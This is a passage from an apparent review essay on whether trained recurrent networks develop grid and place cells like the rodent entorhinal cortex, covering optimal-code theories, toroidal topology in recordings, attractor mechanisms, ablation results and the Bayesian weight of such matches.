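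In the sweep of 11,000 networks, Gaussian targets produced no lattices, so the distance requirement probably makes a difference. It may favour hexagons because a hexagonal arrangement of waves preserves distances over much longer steps than a square one. Suppose a module contains waves in two directions at right angles, each represented by a sine unit and a cosine unit. For tiny steps, the change in activity is the same in every direction, but for a step of a quarter of a wavelength, it is about 5% larger along the diagonal than along a wave's direction. With three waves at 60° to one another, the largest difference is about 0.1%.

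Hexagons of this kind don't depend on path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe a 2024 model by Markus Pettersen and colleagues that includes no movement. It adjusts a nonnegative code of fixed overall size so that distances between nearby positions match distances between activity patterns, with an extra term for the summed activity. Hexagonal units appeared, but their orientations fell into two groups 30° apart, as in the networks that compress centre-surround place cells. Requiring path integration as well gave a single aligned module. Hexagons appear when the extra term sums the activities but not when it sums their squares, which Dorrell and Whittington call a mathematical puzzle.

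None of these distance-preserving models explains why there are several modules. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations* gives each module its own scale in advance. Its predecessors, *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* (2018) and *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020), also divided the units into blocks beforehand.

### A model by the critics

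Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, who had argued that trained path integrators rarely develop grids, then worked with colleagues to build a network that does. *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as self-supervised because it compares the network's own activity patterns with one another and supplies no readout target. In the sweep, the three had suggested that lattices might be necessary for a code with an enormous range and built-in error correction. The 2023 paper starts from the mathematical result that codes with several periods have both properties.

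The network has ReLU units, overall activity of a fixed size, and a recurrent matrix that depends on the current movement, like $W(d)$ above. According to Dorrell and Whittington, training uses three losses, which separate the patterns for different positions, preserve distances, and limit how much of its capacity the network uses. Several modules emerged, each with aligned axes.

| Model | Requirements | What emerged |
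|---|---|---|
| Dorrell and colleagues | One matrix per displacement; separation of positions, with little reward beyond $\sigma$; nonnegative, bounded activity | Several hexagonal modules |
| *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* | Gaussian place-cell readout with nonnegative weights; accurate updates; equal steps change activity equally | Hexagonal units, in modules set beforehand |
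| Pettersen and colleagues, 2024 | Preserved distances; a term for summed activity; nonnegative activity of fixed size | Hexagonal units with one spacing and two groups of orientations |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Separation of positions; preserved distances; limited capacity; movement-dependent matrices; nonnegative activity of fixed size | Several aligned hexagonal modules |

This model weakens the suspicion that grids need a specially designed place-cell target, and it is more convincing because its builders had no stake in defending the earlier networks. It also adds evidence that training can find a code with several aligned modules. But it doesn't independently confirm the theory by Dorrell and colleagues, because both use the same kind of separation loss. Dorrell and Whittington know of no other model in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution.

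The critics' earlier objection that learning to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid cells also still stands. Their own network had to meet several other requirements to produce them.

### When a grid code is the best code

Dorrell and Whittington bring these results together by asking how the best nonnegative code depends on whether the system path-integrates, whether it has few or many units compared with the number of positions, and whether its objective is linear or nonlinear.

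A linear objective rewards every increase in the separation between two positions equally. Suppose code P separates one pair of positions by a squared distance of 12 but gives another pair identical patterns, while code Q separates both pairs by 5. P scores better on a linear objective, because its total is 12 and Q's is 10. With $\sigma=1$, the exponential loss is about 1.00 for P and 0.16 for Q, so it favors Q, which distinguishes both pairs. A nonlinear objective like this suits a brain region that can respond to combinations of active units, since any separation large enough to survive noise is enough.

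| Objective | Path integration | Few units | Many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | Place cells | Place cells |
| Linear | Yes | One grid module | Place cells |
| Nonlinear | No | Irregular multiple fields | Place cells |
| Nonlinear | Yes | Several aligned grid modules | Place cells |

The table shows why so many networks have developed only one grid module. Networks trained to reproduce place cells through weighted sums have, in effect, a linear objective, and combining modules doesn't help with that. The table also shows that efficiency alone doesn't select grid codes, although researchers have often described them as the efficient way to represent space because they can encode far more positions than place codes. Irregular multi-field cells are more efficient. The cells in a grid module all fail to distinguish the same pairs of positions, whereas irregular cells fail on different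 pairs and can compensate for each other. Grid cells do better only when the system also has to update the code from its own movements.

The last column matters most for the question of convergence. When units are plentiful, the result is always place cells, because a simple place code can then cover the environment finely enough. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that larger and more capable networks converge on grid cells. Enlarging a network while keeping its environment fixed should make grids less likely.

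A supporter of convergence could reply that large systems would then still agree, but on place cells. They could add that how many neurons count as plentiful depends on the size of the world. Dorrell and Whittington estimate that a rat has only tens of thousands of grid cells. An animal that covers a 100 m by 100 m square and resolves positions to 10 cm must distinguish a million positions, so even a large brain may be short of neurons. But this argument implies that the code depends on the ratio of units to positions, and that capability matters only to the extent that it changes that ratio.

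The evidence for the last column is also weaker than for the rest. An earlier mathematical result by Sengupta and colleagues covers the linear objective without path integration, for infinitely many units. Dorrell and Whittington state that they found the same for path integration and for the nonlinear objective, but they don't show the simulations.

### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington mostly found the framework useful, though one thought the article argued for path integration more than it reviewed the alternatives. All three said the article overstated the experimental evidence. Path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, and even the best experiment, which removed a receptor and disrupted grid cells selectively, allows other interpretations. One reviewer added that grids become irregular in large environments and in three dimensions, where animals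 still path-integrate to some extent, which raises the question of how they do it. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down these claims, but they still think the perturbation experiments, theories and circuit models together support the same conclusion.

Another objection concerns alignment, which Dorrell and Whittington use to reject theories without path integration. Real modules are less uniform than the theory assumes. A grid cell's fields consistently differ in strength, and a 2025 study by Redman and colleagues found a small but robust spread of orientations and spacings within single modules. The reviewer suggested that this variation might carry information about location, and if so, theories based on efficient coding deserve more credit. Dorrell and Whittington replied that networks trained to path-integrate can reproduce a spread of angles, while nobody has observed the two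 groups of cells oriented 30° apart that the other theories produce. That seems a good answer, because a small spread around a common orientation is very different from two separate orientations.

A reviewer also asked whether the need for a nonlinear objective might be a sign that something is wrong. If path integration and efficiency produce only one module, perhaps the other modules exist for an entirely different reason. Dorrell and Whittington called their explanation the most parsimonious available and said that alternatives don't seem to exist at present. This is fair, but their explanation of several modules still depends on one kind of loss function.

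The sharpest disagreement was about method. One reviewer argued that a modeler can either assume the function and search for the biological settings, or fix the settings from biology and test the function, but that adjusting both until grids appear supports no firm conclusion about either. Dorrell and Whittington rejected the distinction. They argued that a theory includes its parameters, so a theory that works only for specific values is a claim that those values hold. This defence is reasonable if researchers can check the values. They can check the number of neurons and the sign of firing rates, but it is harder to say how they would measure $\sigma$ in a rat.

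### Grids from predicting what comes next

In all the models described so far, the training signal or the loss refers to positions or distances in space. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) trains a network without any such reference. The network has 2,048 units, half of which receive outside input. This input consists of the animal's speed, how far it has just turned, and 1,024 sensory channels that each vary smoothly across a square arena 2.2 m wide. The researchers mask some of the channels at random, and the network has to predict the complete sensory input at the next step.

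The network also has some features of real circuits. Each unit stays either excitatory or inhibitory throughout training, as neurons do under Dale's law, and 80% of the units are excitatory. Activity is nonnegative, more active units are noisier, and the constant term $b$ in the recurrent equation is zero.

After training, Wang and colleagues counted 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like units. Most of the grid-like units were among those without outside input, and their average spacing was about 26 cm. So both types of cell can apparently arise from one objective that refers to neither. Of these models, this one comes closest to what supporters of convergence have in mind, because predicting the next observation is a very general task.

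The evidence for grid-like units is weaker than the evidence for place-like units. Across ten random starting points, the networks averaged 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). Wang and colleagues required a grid score above 0.3, compared with 0.8 in the sweep of 11,000 networks, and lowered the threshold to 0.1 for 1,000 further networks with different noise levels, masking and decay rates. Nearly all of these further networks developed place cells. Grid-like patterns were more common when activity was noisy and did not appear when the researchers masked much of the input. The criteria don't include a comparison with smoothed noise, the test that Banino and colleagues' units failed.

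Dale's law seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues let every unit have both excitatory and inhibitory connections, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and the others had stripes or irregular fields. When they let the network learn the constant term, no units qualified as grid-like, although place cells still appeared. They suggest that grids depend on inhibitory feedback, which a learned constant can bypass by lowering activity everywhere. This fits older hand-built models, where inhibition between neurons on a sheet helps produce the lattice. But the comparison appears to involve single networks. The number of grid-like units averages 30 with a standard deviation of 19, so 58 is a lucky result and 3 isn't far outside the normal range. The change to stripes is more persuasive than the drop in numbers, and repeating the comparison from several starting points would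 help settle whether Dale's law matters.

Both types of unit also appeared when the researchers removed the movement input. This does not necessarily contradict the view that grids exist for path integration. The network still has to work out where the next step leads, and Wang and colleagues point out that it could infer its movement from successive observations, because these change smoothly as the animal moves.

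Alignment would be a better test, because theories without path integration predict hexagons but not aligned modules. Wang and colleagues describe their grids as a single module because the units have similar periods. They plot the units' orientations but don't report how closely these match, and they don't test whether the units are shifted copies of one another, so we don't know whether the units form a module in the full sense. Measuring orientations would be especially informative in the networks without movement input. Two groups 30° apart would support the standard theory about path integration, while a common orientation would count against it, unless those networks had learned to infer their movement.

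The result also seems to conflict with the table of best codes. At a resolution of 10 cm, the arena has roughly 480 positions, far fewer than the network's 2,048 units, so place cells alone should have been best. Noise may reduce the effective number of units. Or perhaps training produces a code that isn't the best one, in which case calculations of the best code predict poorly what learners do.

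Wang and colleagues tested the model in other situations. Place cells developed before grid cells, as in young rats. Grids broke up in a maze of parallel corridors and recovered in the open arena. In three dimensions, the grid fields were ordered locally but not globally, as in flying bats, whereas the theory of Dorrell and colleagues predicts a regular lattice. Experimenters had already reported all these effects. But the model also predicts that place fields will stay where they are when the corridors are added, which the original maze experiment didn't report.

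### Place codes without grids

Another network shows how far a system can get without grid units. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a network to path-integrate in six different arenas. The target was the true coordinates, but the network didn't output coordinates directly. A fixed decoder computed them from the activities $p_i$ of the output units:

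$$\hat x=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mu_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average position at which unit $i$ is active, weighted by its activity. The only other loss was a penalty on the activity of the recurrent units.

The output units developed single, rounded fields like those of place cells. When the simulated animal moved to a different arena, many fields moved to unrelated locations, and they returned when it came back. The most active recurrent units responded to the arena's borders. None looked like grid cells, although the network path-integrated successfully.

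The decoder strongly favours place cells, even though nobody supplied them as a target. On a track with 12 positions, a simple grid code might have two modules, A with three units and B with four. Unit A0 is active at 0, 3, 6 and 9, so its average position is 4.5. Unit B0 is active at 0, 4 and 8, so its average is 4. Both units are active at position 0, where the decoder returns 4.25. A grid code in the output layer would therefore always give an estimate near the middle of the track. Pettersen and colleagues say that place cells inspired the decoder, and they left the exact shape of the fields free. The single fields thus result partly from the choice of decoder, just as hexagons result partly from a centre-surround target. The border units, the remapping and the absence of grids upstream are more informative, because the decoder doesn't read the recurrent units directly.

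In open arenas, the centres of the place fields formed clusters arranged in a hexagonal pattern, which was the only trace of a lattice. Pettersen and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar clustering in place cells recorded from mice. So a hexagonal arrangement can arise in a population whose units have one field each, and it may arise more easily than grid cells do.

### Natural requirements or a search for grids

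Researchers assembled these requirements while looking for grids. Dorrell and Whittington explain that linear objectives led to single modules, and that this failing motivated the nonlinear one. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that their theory extracts and simplifies the ideas that made hexagons optimal in two earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues drew on four existing approaches to grid cells. A modeler who tries enough combinations of requirements will find one that produces grids, and it will seem more natural in hindsight than it would have beforehand.

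But a requirement can be good regardless of how it was found. One useful test is whether anyone would have expected it of an animal if grid cells had never been discovered. Path integration, nonnegative firing and a limited number of neurons easily meet this test. The nonlinear objective does too, since an animal gains little from further separating its representations of two places it can already tell apart while it confuses two others.

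The requirement that the code preserve distances is harder to justify. Such a code would help an animal judge how far apart two places are, but the animal could also learn to compute this from a code that distorts distances. Wang and colleagues propose that a system that predicts its next observation will meet the requirement automatically, because neighbouring places look and smell alike and the system will encode them similarly. That explains why nearby places have similar codes, but it doesn't obviously explain why the code changes equally in every direction. The dependence on a sum of activities instead of a sum of squares looks more like a setting that somebody found by trial and error.

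A theory's predictions can be tested whatever motivated the theory. Dorrell and colleagues calculated that neighbouring modules should be rotated relative to each other by a small angle, usually about 4° and between 3° and 8° depending on the shape of the fields, because larger overlaps between their frequencies would waste capacity. The recordings by Stensola and colleagues seemed to agree, but they were already ten years old, so the theory could have been tuned to them. Dorrell and Whittington say that recordings from 2025 agree as well. Nobody could have tuned the theory to those data, so they support it modestly, though the report of agreement comes from the theory's own author.

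The table of best codes allows a more direct test. A researcher could train one network with a fixed number of units in larger and larger arenas, changing nothing else. The network should develop place cells while the arena has few positions, and grid modules once the positions outnumber the units. Before training, the researcher can estimate the arena size at which this switch should occur.

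## Whether matching codes work the same way inside

The models in the last section count as successes because their units' rate maps look like those of grid cells. But a rate map can't show how a network keeps track of its position. The toy system had exactly the right rate maps, yet it tracked its position with a separate running total. To find out whether trained networks do something similar, researchers have examined the activity of whole populations, removed units, and compared networks with recordings from rats and mice.

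### Why a grid module's activity forms a torus

On the 12-position track, the three units of module A take turns, so a walk along the track sends the module's activity round and round a loop. A real module does something similar in two dimensions. As *Hexagons all the way down* explains, its cells are shifted copies of one another, so their joint activity repeats whenever the lattice does. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are steps from one field to two of its neighbours, 60° apart, then

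$$g(x+v_1)=g(x+v_2)=g(x)$$

at every position $x$, where $g(x)$ lists the activity of all the cells. Two angles are therefore enough to describe the state of the module. We write the position as $x=a_1v_1+a_2v_2$, drop the whole numbers from $a_1$ and $a_2$, and multiply what remains by 360°. In a module with a spacing of 60 cm, a rat that runs 90 cm along the first direction takes the first angle once around the circle and then another 180°, while the second angle stays put.

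A surface with two independent circular directions is a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Rolling a single rhombus-shaped tile of the lattice into a tube and joining the tube's ends makes a torus. The activity patterns of a place code for the same arena instead form a sheet with edges, like the arena's floor.

The shape is topological, meaning it includes only properties that survive stretching and bending. Two codes can both form a torus even if most of the distances between activity patterns differ from one code to the other. A shared torus is therefore a weaker match than a shared geometry, which requires equal distances.

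### The torus in rats

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape in three rats. They used silicon probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once, and found six modules with between 66 and 189 grid cells each. For every module, they treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and then reduced the space to six dimensions. (An ideal lattice needs exactly six, since it combines three waves and each wave takes up two.)

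To identify the shape, they imagined a ball around every point and let all the balls grow at once. As the balls merge, holes appear and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes belong to the shape, while short-lived ones usually come from noise. A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this combination when the rats foraged in an open arena, and these features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

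By itself, this adds little to what the rate maps already show, because shifted copies of one lattice have to form a torus. Tests in which the lattice breaks down or the rat stays still are more informative. Gardner and colleagues let the rats run on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the firing fields lost their strict regularity. The torus remained, and most cells kept their places on it. A cell's preferred location on the torus moved by about 32° on average between the arena and the track, compared with 136° when the researchers shuffled the cells. So the track seems to distort how the module maps the room onto the torus, but not the torus itself.

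While the rats slept in a small box, five of the six modules formed a torus during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. One of the exceptions had only 72 cells, which may have been too few. In the other, the torus appeared in slow-wave sleep when the researchers analysed only the cells that fire in bursts.

The persistence in sleep could help distinguish between two broad explanations of how the torus arises. In feedforward models, grid cells inherit their patterns from other spatial inputs, such as place cells. If those inputs change their relations to one another, as place cells do, the torus should change too. In attractor models, connections within the grid system allow only certain combinations of active cells, whatever the input. Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict a torus that stays the same across environments and sleep, although feedforward inputs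 may also contribute.

*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes a torus in the grid cell activity of a mouse running in place on a wheel. The activity moved mostly in one direction around the torus, as if the mouse were adding up its steps.

However, wiring may not be the only reason a torus appears in recordings. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, analysed real data and a simple model and concluded that rhythmic activity plays a key role. In animals trained to navigate without the usual sensory and balance signals, entorhinal activity tended to form a ring instead of a torus.

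### Which trained networks have the same shape

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (2023), Vemund Schøyen and colleagues looked for a torus in a trained network. They trained the design of Sorscher and colleagues, with its centre-surround target, in three environments at once, each with its own random arrangement of simulated place cells. They sorted the 4,096 recurrent units into 18 clusters by their activity. Three clusters, with 604 units in total, together formed a torus in all three environments.

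Most of the units in the torus were band cells, whose rate maps show parallel stripes, rather than grid-like units. Schøyen and colleagues found that only 56 of the 604 units with the highest grid scores belonged to the torus, whereas a random selection would include about 89. The units with high grid scores did not form a simple shape.

A torus requires only two angles, so stripes can produce the same shape as hexagons. Each band cell follows one of these angles. In the mouse recordings, each angle on its own also traced stripes across the arena floor. Two groups of band cells with different orientations therefore form a torus, even without grid cells. This network and a rat's module have the same topology, but the network's torus comes mainly from a different type of cell.

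Between environments, the toroidal units mostly shifted their patterns together, as grid cells in a real module do when an animal changes rooms. The units' orientation changed by less than 2° on average, though in many experiments grid cells rotate as well as shift.

### The principle of isomorphism

In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest why the torus could be more widely shared than the hexagons. They propose that a task's structure constrains the topology of the population code that supports it but leaves the tuning of single cells open. For navigation on a flat surface, they give two arguments that each lead to a torus.

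The first starts from path integration. Movements add up in any order, so 3 m east and 4 m north lead to the same place as 4 m north and 3 m east. The code has to reproduce this addition with firing rates that can't grow without limit. If the set of states is also connected and smooth, a mathematical classification shows that it must be a torus, and two dimensions of movement require a torus with two circular directions. For heading, the same reasoning gives a ring.

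Their second argument uses distance. The floor is flat, so the code should have a flat internal geometry. It should also be bounded, have no edges, and keep left and right distinct. For such a surface $M$, the Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates the curvature $K$ to a whole number $\chi$ that depends only on the topology:

$$\int_M K\,dA=2\pi\chi(M)$$

If $K$ is zero everywhere, $\chi$ must be zero. A sphere has $\chi=2$, so it has to curve somewhere. Only the torus and the Klein bottle have $\chi=0$, and the Klein bottle doesn't keep left and right distinct.

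The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the code is bounded and has no edges. Two linear units that add up coordinates path-integrate perfectly, but their activity is unbounded. A place code for one room is bounded but has edges. Both work well in a limited space, so training in a small arena puts little pressure on a network to form a torus. Xu and colleagues specify that they mean a code for space that continues indefinitely, not for the box used in an experiment.

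The researchers also tested whether a torus is enough to produce hexagons. Their network first maps each position onto a built-in torus, and then onto 32 nonnegative units whose overall activity has a fixed size. They trained the network to preserve distances between nearby positions, and varied the torus's size in the space of activity patterns. Hexagonal fields appeared only at intermediate sizes. The fields were diffuse when the torus was small and tended towards squares when it was large. So the same topology and distance requirement can occur with several kinds of rate map.

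Xu and colleagues conclude that the task constrains topology most tightly, which fits the wagon-wheel recordings, where the grids became distorted but the torus didn't. This suggests that researchers who compare networks by grid score are looking at one of the less constrained features. In three dimensions, the same principle predicts a torus with three circular directions, but recordings from flying bats suggest that they reuse a two-dimensional torus aligned with their plane of flight. Xu and colleagues reply that bats may not need equally precise path integration in every direction. That is plausible, but it means that the task's structure can't be inferred from the space alone.

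### How an attractor could add up movements

Topology doesn't determine how activity moves over the torus as the animal moves. The leading explanation for this movement in brains is the continuous attractor network, which theorists first developed to model heading. In this model, neurons form a ring, each representing one direction, and their connections keep a single bump of activity stable anywhere on the ring. Two other groups respond to both the current heading and turning, one to left turns and the other to right turns. Their connections back to the ring are offset slightly in the direction of the turn, so the bump moves right during a right turn. Experiments have confirmed this kind of circuit in fruit flies.

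For position, the ring becomes a torus. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), by Burak and Fiete, presents one such model of grid cells. Conjunctive cells, which fire on a hexagonal lattice but only when the animal faces a particular direction, push the bump. Each pure grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same fields and various preferred headings. Each conjunctive cell excites a pure grid cell whose fields lie slightly further along its preferred heading.

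On the track, unit A1 would excite a rightward cell and a leftward cell. The rightward cell would project to A2 and the leftward cell to A0. If the animal moves right, the rightward cell is more active, and A2 takes over. For a smooth bump $g(\phi)$ along one direction of the torus, suppose the connections have a displacement of $\delta$ and the movement signal $v$ strengthens one group while weakening the other. The pure cell at angle $\phi$ then receives

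$$(1+v)\,g(\phi-\delta)+(1-v)\,g(\phi+\delta)\approx 2\,g(\phi-v\delta)$$

when $\delta$ is small. This is the current bump moved by $v\delta$. With a displacement of 10° and $v=0.5$, the input peaks 5° ahead of the present bump, and with $v=0$ it stays where it is. The other connections keep the bump's shape and height. Since the wiring is the same all over the torus, it works at any position.

There is good evidence for parts of this circuit. Conjunctive cells made up 188 of the 847 grid cells in the recordings by Gardner and colleagues. According to Dorrell and Whittington, Vollan and colleagues estimated connections between pure and conjunctive grid cells from the timing of their spikes, and found the displaced pattern that the model predicts. Dorrell and Whittington call this a "ringing endorsement". The result is impressive because the model specifies which cells should connect to which,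 and nobody could have worked that out from rate maps. But spike timing is only indirect evidence of a connection, because two neurons can also fire in sequence when a third drives both.

An older alternative to attractor models, in which grids come from interference between rhythms, doesn't explain conjunctive cells. Attractor models also leave some questions open. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* reports that attractors of different geometry produce rate maps with similar spacing and regularity. Gardner and colleagues say that their recordings don't determine how the network is wired, or whether the wiring is innate or learned.

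### Trained networks that integrate with stripes

The removal experiments by Schøyen and colleagues suggest that trained networks work differently. They switched off units ten at a time by setting all their incoming weights to zero, then measured the error in position after 20 steps, repeating each experiment 30 times. Removing units with high grid scores raised the error about as much as removing units at random, while removing toroidal units raised it much faster. The torus was still recognisable after they removed 50 toroidal units, but after 200 it had broken down and the network could hardly path-integrate.

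Those 200 units are only about 5% of the network. Removing 200 random units left the torus intact, presumably because only about 30 of them belonged to it. On average, fewer than 20 of the 200 grid-like units would have belonged to the torus. This explains why removing the grid-like units did little harm, but it doesn't show that they do nothing. The error after removing them stayed almost constant along the path, whereas a fault in path integration should make errors accumulate. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid-like units help convert the network's estimate into place-cell activity. They also found two small clusters of border-like units whose removal had a considerable effect, so the network may not rely on the bands alone.

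Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity signals reached the band cells first, band cells and grid cells then path-integrated together, and the grid cells passed on the location. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the network splits a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. A group of band cells tracks movement along each of two directions with an ordinary ring attractor, like the one for heading.

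A module with a spacing of 60 cm shows how this could work. Its lattice combines three waves with stripes 52 cm apart, whose directions are 0°, 60° and 120° from east. If the rat runs 30 cm east, the first wave's phase advances by 208°. The second advances by 104°, because only 15 cm of the run lies along its direction, and the third goes back by 104°. For every movement, the third wave's change equals the second's minus the first's, so two rings that integrate are enough to determine all three waves. A later layer can combine the waves into hexagons without integrating anything. In networks with a centre-surround target, that target favours the hexagonal pattern.

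Chu and colleagues give grid cells a larger role in path integration than Schøyen and colleagues do. They then built a circuit model in which band cells form one-dimensional attractors and drive the grid cells, and present it as a possible account of the brain. *CANNs (2026)*, a software toolkit that one of them co-wrote, contains a version with five modules, each with two sets of band cells and a grid lattice. The model shows that this arrangement can work. If it also describes brains, there should be band cells that receive velocity input before the grid cells do, and researchers would have to explain why the connections of conjunctive cells have the displacement that a two-dimensional attractor needs.

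Dorrell and Whittington regard the mismatch as an unsolved puzzle, and they know of no report of a trained model that uses conjunctive grid cells for path integration. Some of the networks with the best rate maps could not develop such cells. In the model by Schaeffer and colleagues that produced several modules, movement changes the recurrent weights directly, so no unit has to respond to movement. This model therefore offers no evidence on how neurons combine position with movement. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that units switched on and off by movement could replace the weight matrices, but the modeler would then be choosing the mechanism.

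### Predicting neurons that aren't grid cells

Schøyen and colleagues note that Nayebi and colleagues had already found grid units to be fairly unimportant for path integration. That result came from a 2021 project that aimed more broadly to predict the activity of entorhinal neurons in general. Most of these neurons have irregular spatial patterns and don't belong to any of the well-known types.

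The project used 620 neurons from 12 mice that foraged in an arena 1 m wide. The researchers divided the floor into 400 squares and trained many networks to path-integrate, varying the recurrent design, the nonlinearity and the readout target. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the neuron's firing in a random 20% of the squares and tested it on the other 80%. The ceiling was how well neurons from the other mice predicted the same neuron by the same method.

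The best network reached nearly 100% of that ceiling. It had gates, ReLU units and a place-cell target. Three choices mattered:

- ReLU did much better than linear, tanh or sigmoid units, especially when the network had to generalize to an arena of another size.
- With ReLU, networks with gates beat the simpler recurrent ones.
- A place-cell target gave much better predictions than plain coordinates.

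Weighted sums of simulated place cells reached only about half of the ceiling. A model that compresses place cells into a few grid-like patterns predicted grid cells reasonably well but most other neurons badly.

The best network also generalized. When the researchers trained it in an arena 2.2 m wide, it reached 90% of the ceiling for the mice in the smaller arena. For mice on a virtual track, it reached 82%, and it came close to the ceiling once the researchers gave it the positions of the visual landmarks. It also helped reinterpret an effect of reward on firing patterns in rats. The network reproduced much of the change simply because the rats moved differently when there was food to collect.

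Removing units with grid scores above 0.3, more than a fifth of a layer, reduced performance by at most 4%. Removing the same number of irregular units had a similar effect. This agrees with the later result that grid-like units are not special, though the experiment removed irregular units as one group and didn't test for a torus.

These scores are much harder to dismiss as the product of a search for grid cells, because most of the neurons aren't grid cells and the networks never saw neural data in training. But the place-cell target is still a modeler's choice, and one of those that helped most. The test is also more lenient than it looks, because smoothing spreads each neuron's activity over neighbouring squares, and most test squares lie close to ones used for fitting. The researchers themselves doubt that the entorhinal cortex is such a network, and suggest that experiments in a plain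 box are too easy to expose a wrong model.

Even a perfect score would not show that the brain and the network use the same mechanism. The comparison uses rate maps, which discard the order of events, and a weighted sum of units that aren't grid cells can reproduce a grid cell. Three sets of band cells would be enough to approximate one. A network that tracks position with band cells could therefore predict the neurons of a two-dimensional attractor very well.

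### What the mismatch does to the three positions

The trained networks were originally attractive because their rate maps resembled the brain's, which suggested a shared solution. That inference is now much weaker. A supporter of convergence can point to the torus instead, and can describe both mechanisms more coarsely. The brain's attractor and the network's two rings each turn position into angles and push activity around closed loops. They agree at that level, much as the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues all used rotations but differed in their frequencies. But if the level of description is chosen after seeing the results, some agreement can always be found. The principle of isomorphism is more useful because it specifies the level in advance.

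The removal results largely support the view that the match with the brain comes from modelers' choices. The grid units seem to help the networks reproduce their training target more than they help them perform the task. That view is harder to reconcile with the torus formed by the band cells, which nobody was looking for, and with the neurons that nobody had classified. However, Schøyen and colleagues expect the torus to depend on the training settings too, and nobody seems to have repeated the large sweep of those settings while measuring topology instead of grid scores.

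Shared constraints can explain why brains and networks have similar tuning but different mechanisms, if we can identify a constraint that the brain has and the networks lack. One candidate is the need to work in any environment. In an unfamiliar environment, the network of Schøyen and colleagues performed about as badly as before training. Networks trained in 10 or 50 environments learned more slowly and had only faint spatial patterns, whereas the cells in a rat's grid module keep the same relations to one another from room to room. Another candidate is the form of the input. These networks receive velocity as two numbers, east–west and north–south, which may lead them to treat the two directions as separate problems. The brain instead has head-direction cells, and conjunctive cells are also tuned to heading. Researchers could train the same network with each kind of input and check whether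 conjunctive units with displaced connections appear.

Schøyen and colleagues also propose silencing particular cell types in animals. If brains use band cells for path integration, an animal without working grid cells should still find its way in the dark fairly well. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* cites several studies in which lesions to the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells lie, impaired path integration, but a lesion destroys every cell type in the area. The receptor experiment that disrupted grid cells and spared other spatial cells is more specific, and it favours the attractor account. It would have been more decisive if the researchers had also checked whether band cells were disrupted, as they may have been.

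## How much resemblance appears without training on space

Trained networks match the brain only in some ways, and some of these matches are better evidence of convergence than others. A match is evidence only if it would be less likely without convergence, so we need to know how often place-like and grid-like units appear in networks not trained on space, and even in random noise.

### What a match does to the odds

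Let $C$ be the claim that capable learners converge on the brain's spatial code, and $M$ the discovery of grid-like units in a trained network. By Bayes' rule, the discovery changes the odds of $C$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(C\mid M)}{P(\text{not }C\mid M)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(M\mid C)}{P(M\mid\text{not }C)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the match counts as evidence for convergence. Suppose someone gives convergence a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before seeing any networks. The percentages below are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the third column.

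| Situation | Chance of a match if learners converge | Chance of a match otherwise | Odds multiplied by | New probability of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-like units are rare without convergence | 90% | 2% | 45 | 92% |
| Grid-like units are common without convergence | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Modelers adjust the network until it matches | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | About 1 | About 20% |

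Reaching the last row doesn't take much adjusting. If each design has an independent 2% chance of producing grid-like units by luck, a modeler who tries 20 designs has a 33% chance of at least one success, and a modeler who tries 100 has an 87% chance. If readers hear only about the success, the multiplier falls from 45 to about 3 with 20 designs and about 1.15 with 100.

Lenient criteria have the same effect. If one random map in a thousand passes the test for a grid cell, a network of 4,096 units has a 98% chance of containing at least one unit that passes by luck.

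Failures count too. With the numbers in the first row, a network without grid-like units has a probability of 10% under convergence and 98% otherwise, so each such network divides the odds by almost 10. Anyone who believed the 90% figure should have given it up after the sweep of 11,000 networks by Schaeffer and colleagues. (A version of convergence that covers only content never predicted grid-like units, so it loses nothing.)

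It is hard to put real numbers in the third column because nobody can list all the ways learners might fail to converge. But researchers can at least run the usual tests on systems that have no reason to resemble a rat's brain.

### Image-recognition networks in a virtual room

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) ran such tests on networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. They used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, a design with fewer built-in assumptions about images. They tested each network both with random weights and after training on object recognition. None of the networks received information about movement or had training in the room.

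The room was a virtual laboratory with a square area in which a simulated animal could move. Luo and colleagues divided this area into a 17 by 17 grid and took 24 pictures at each of the 289 locations, turning the camera by 15° each time, for a total of 6,936 pictures. They fed the pictures into the networks and used weighted sums of the units' activity to estimate the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. They fitted the weights on a random sample of locations and tested them on the others.

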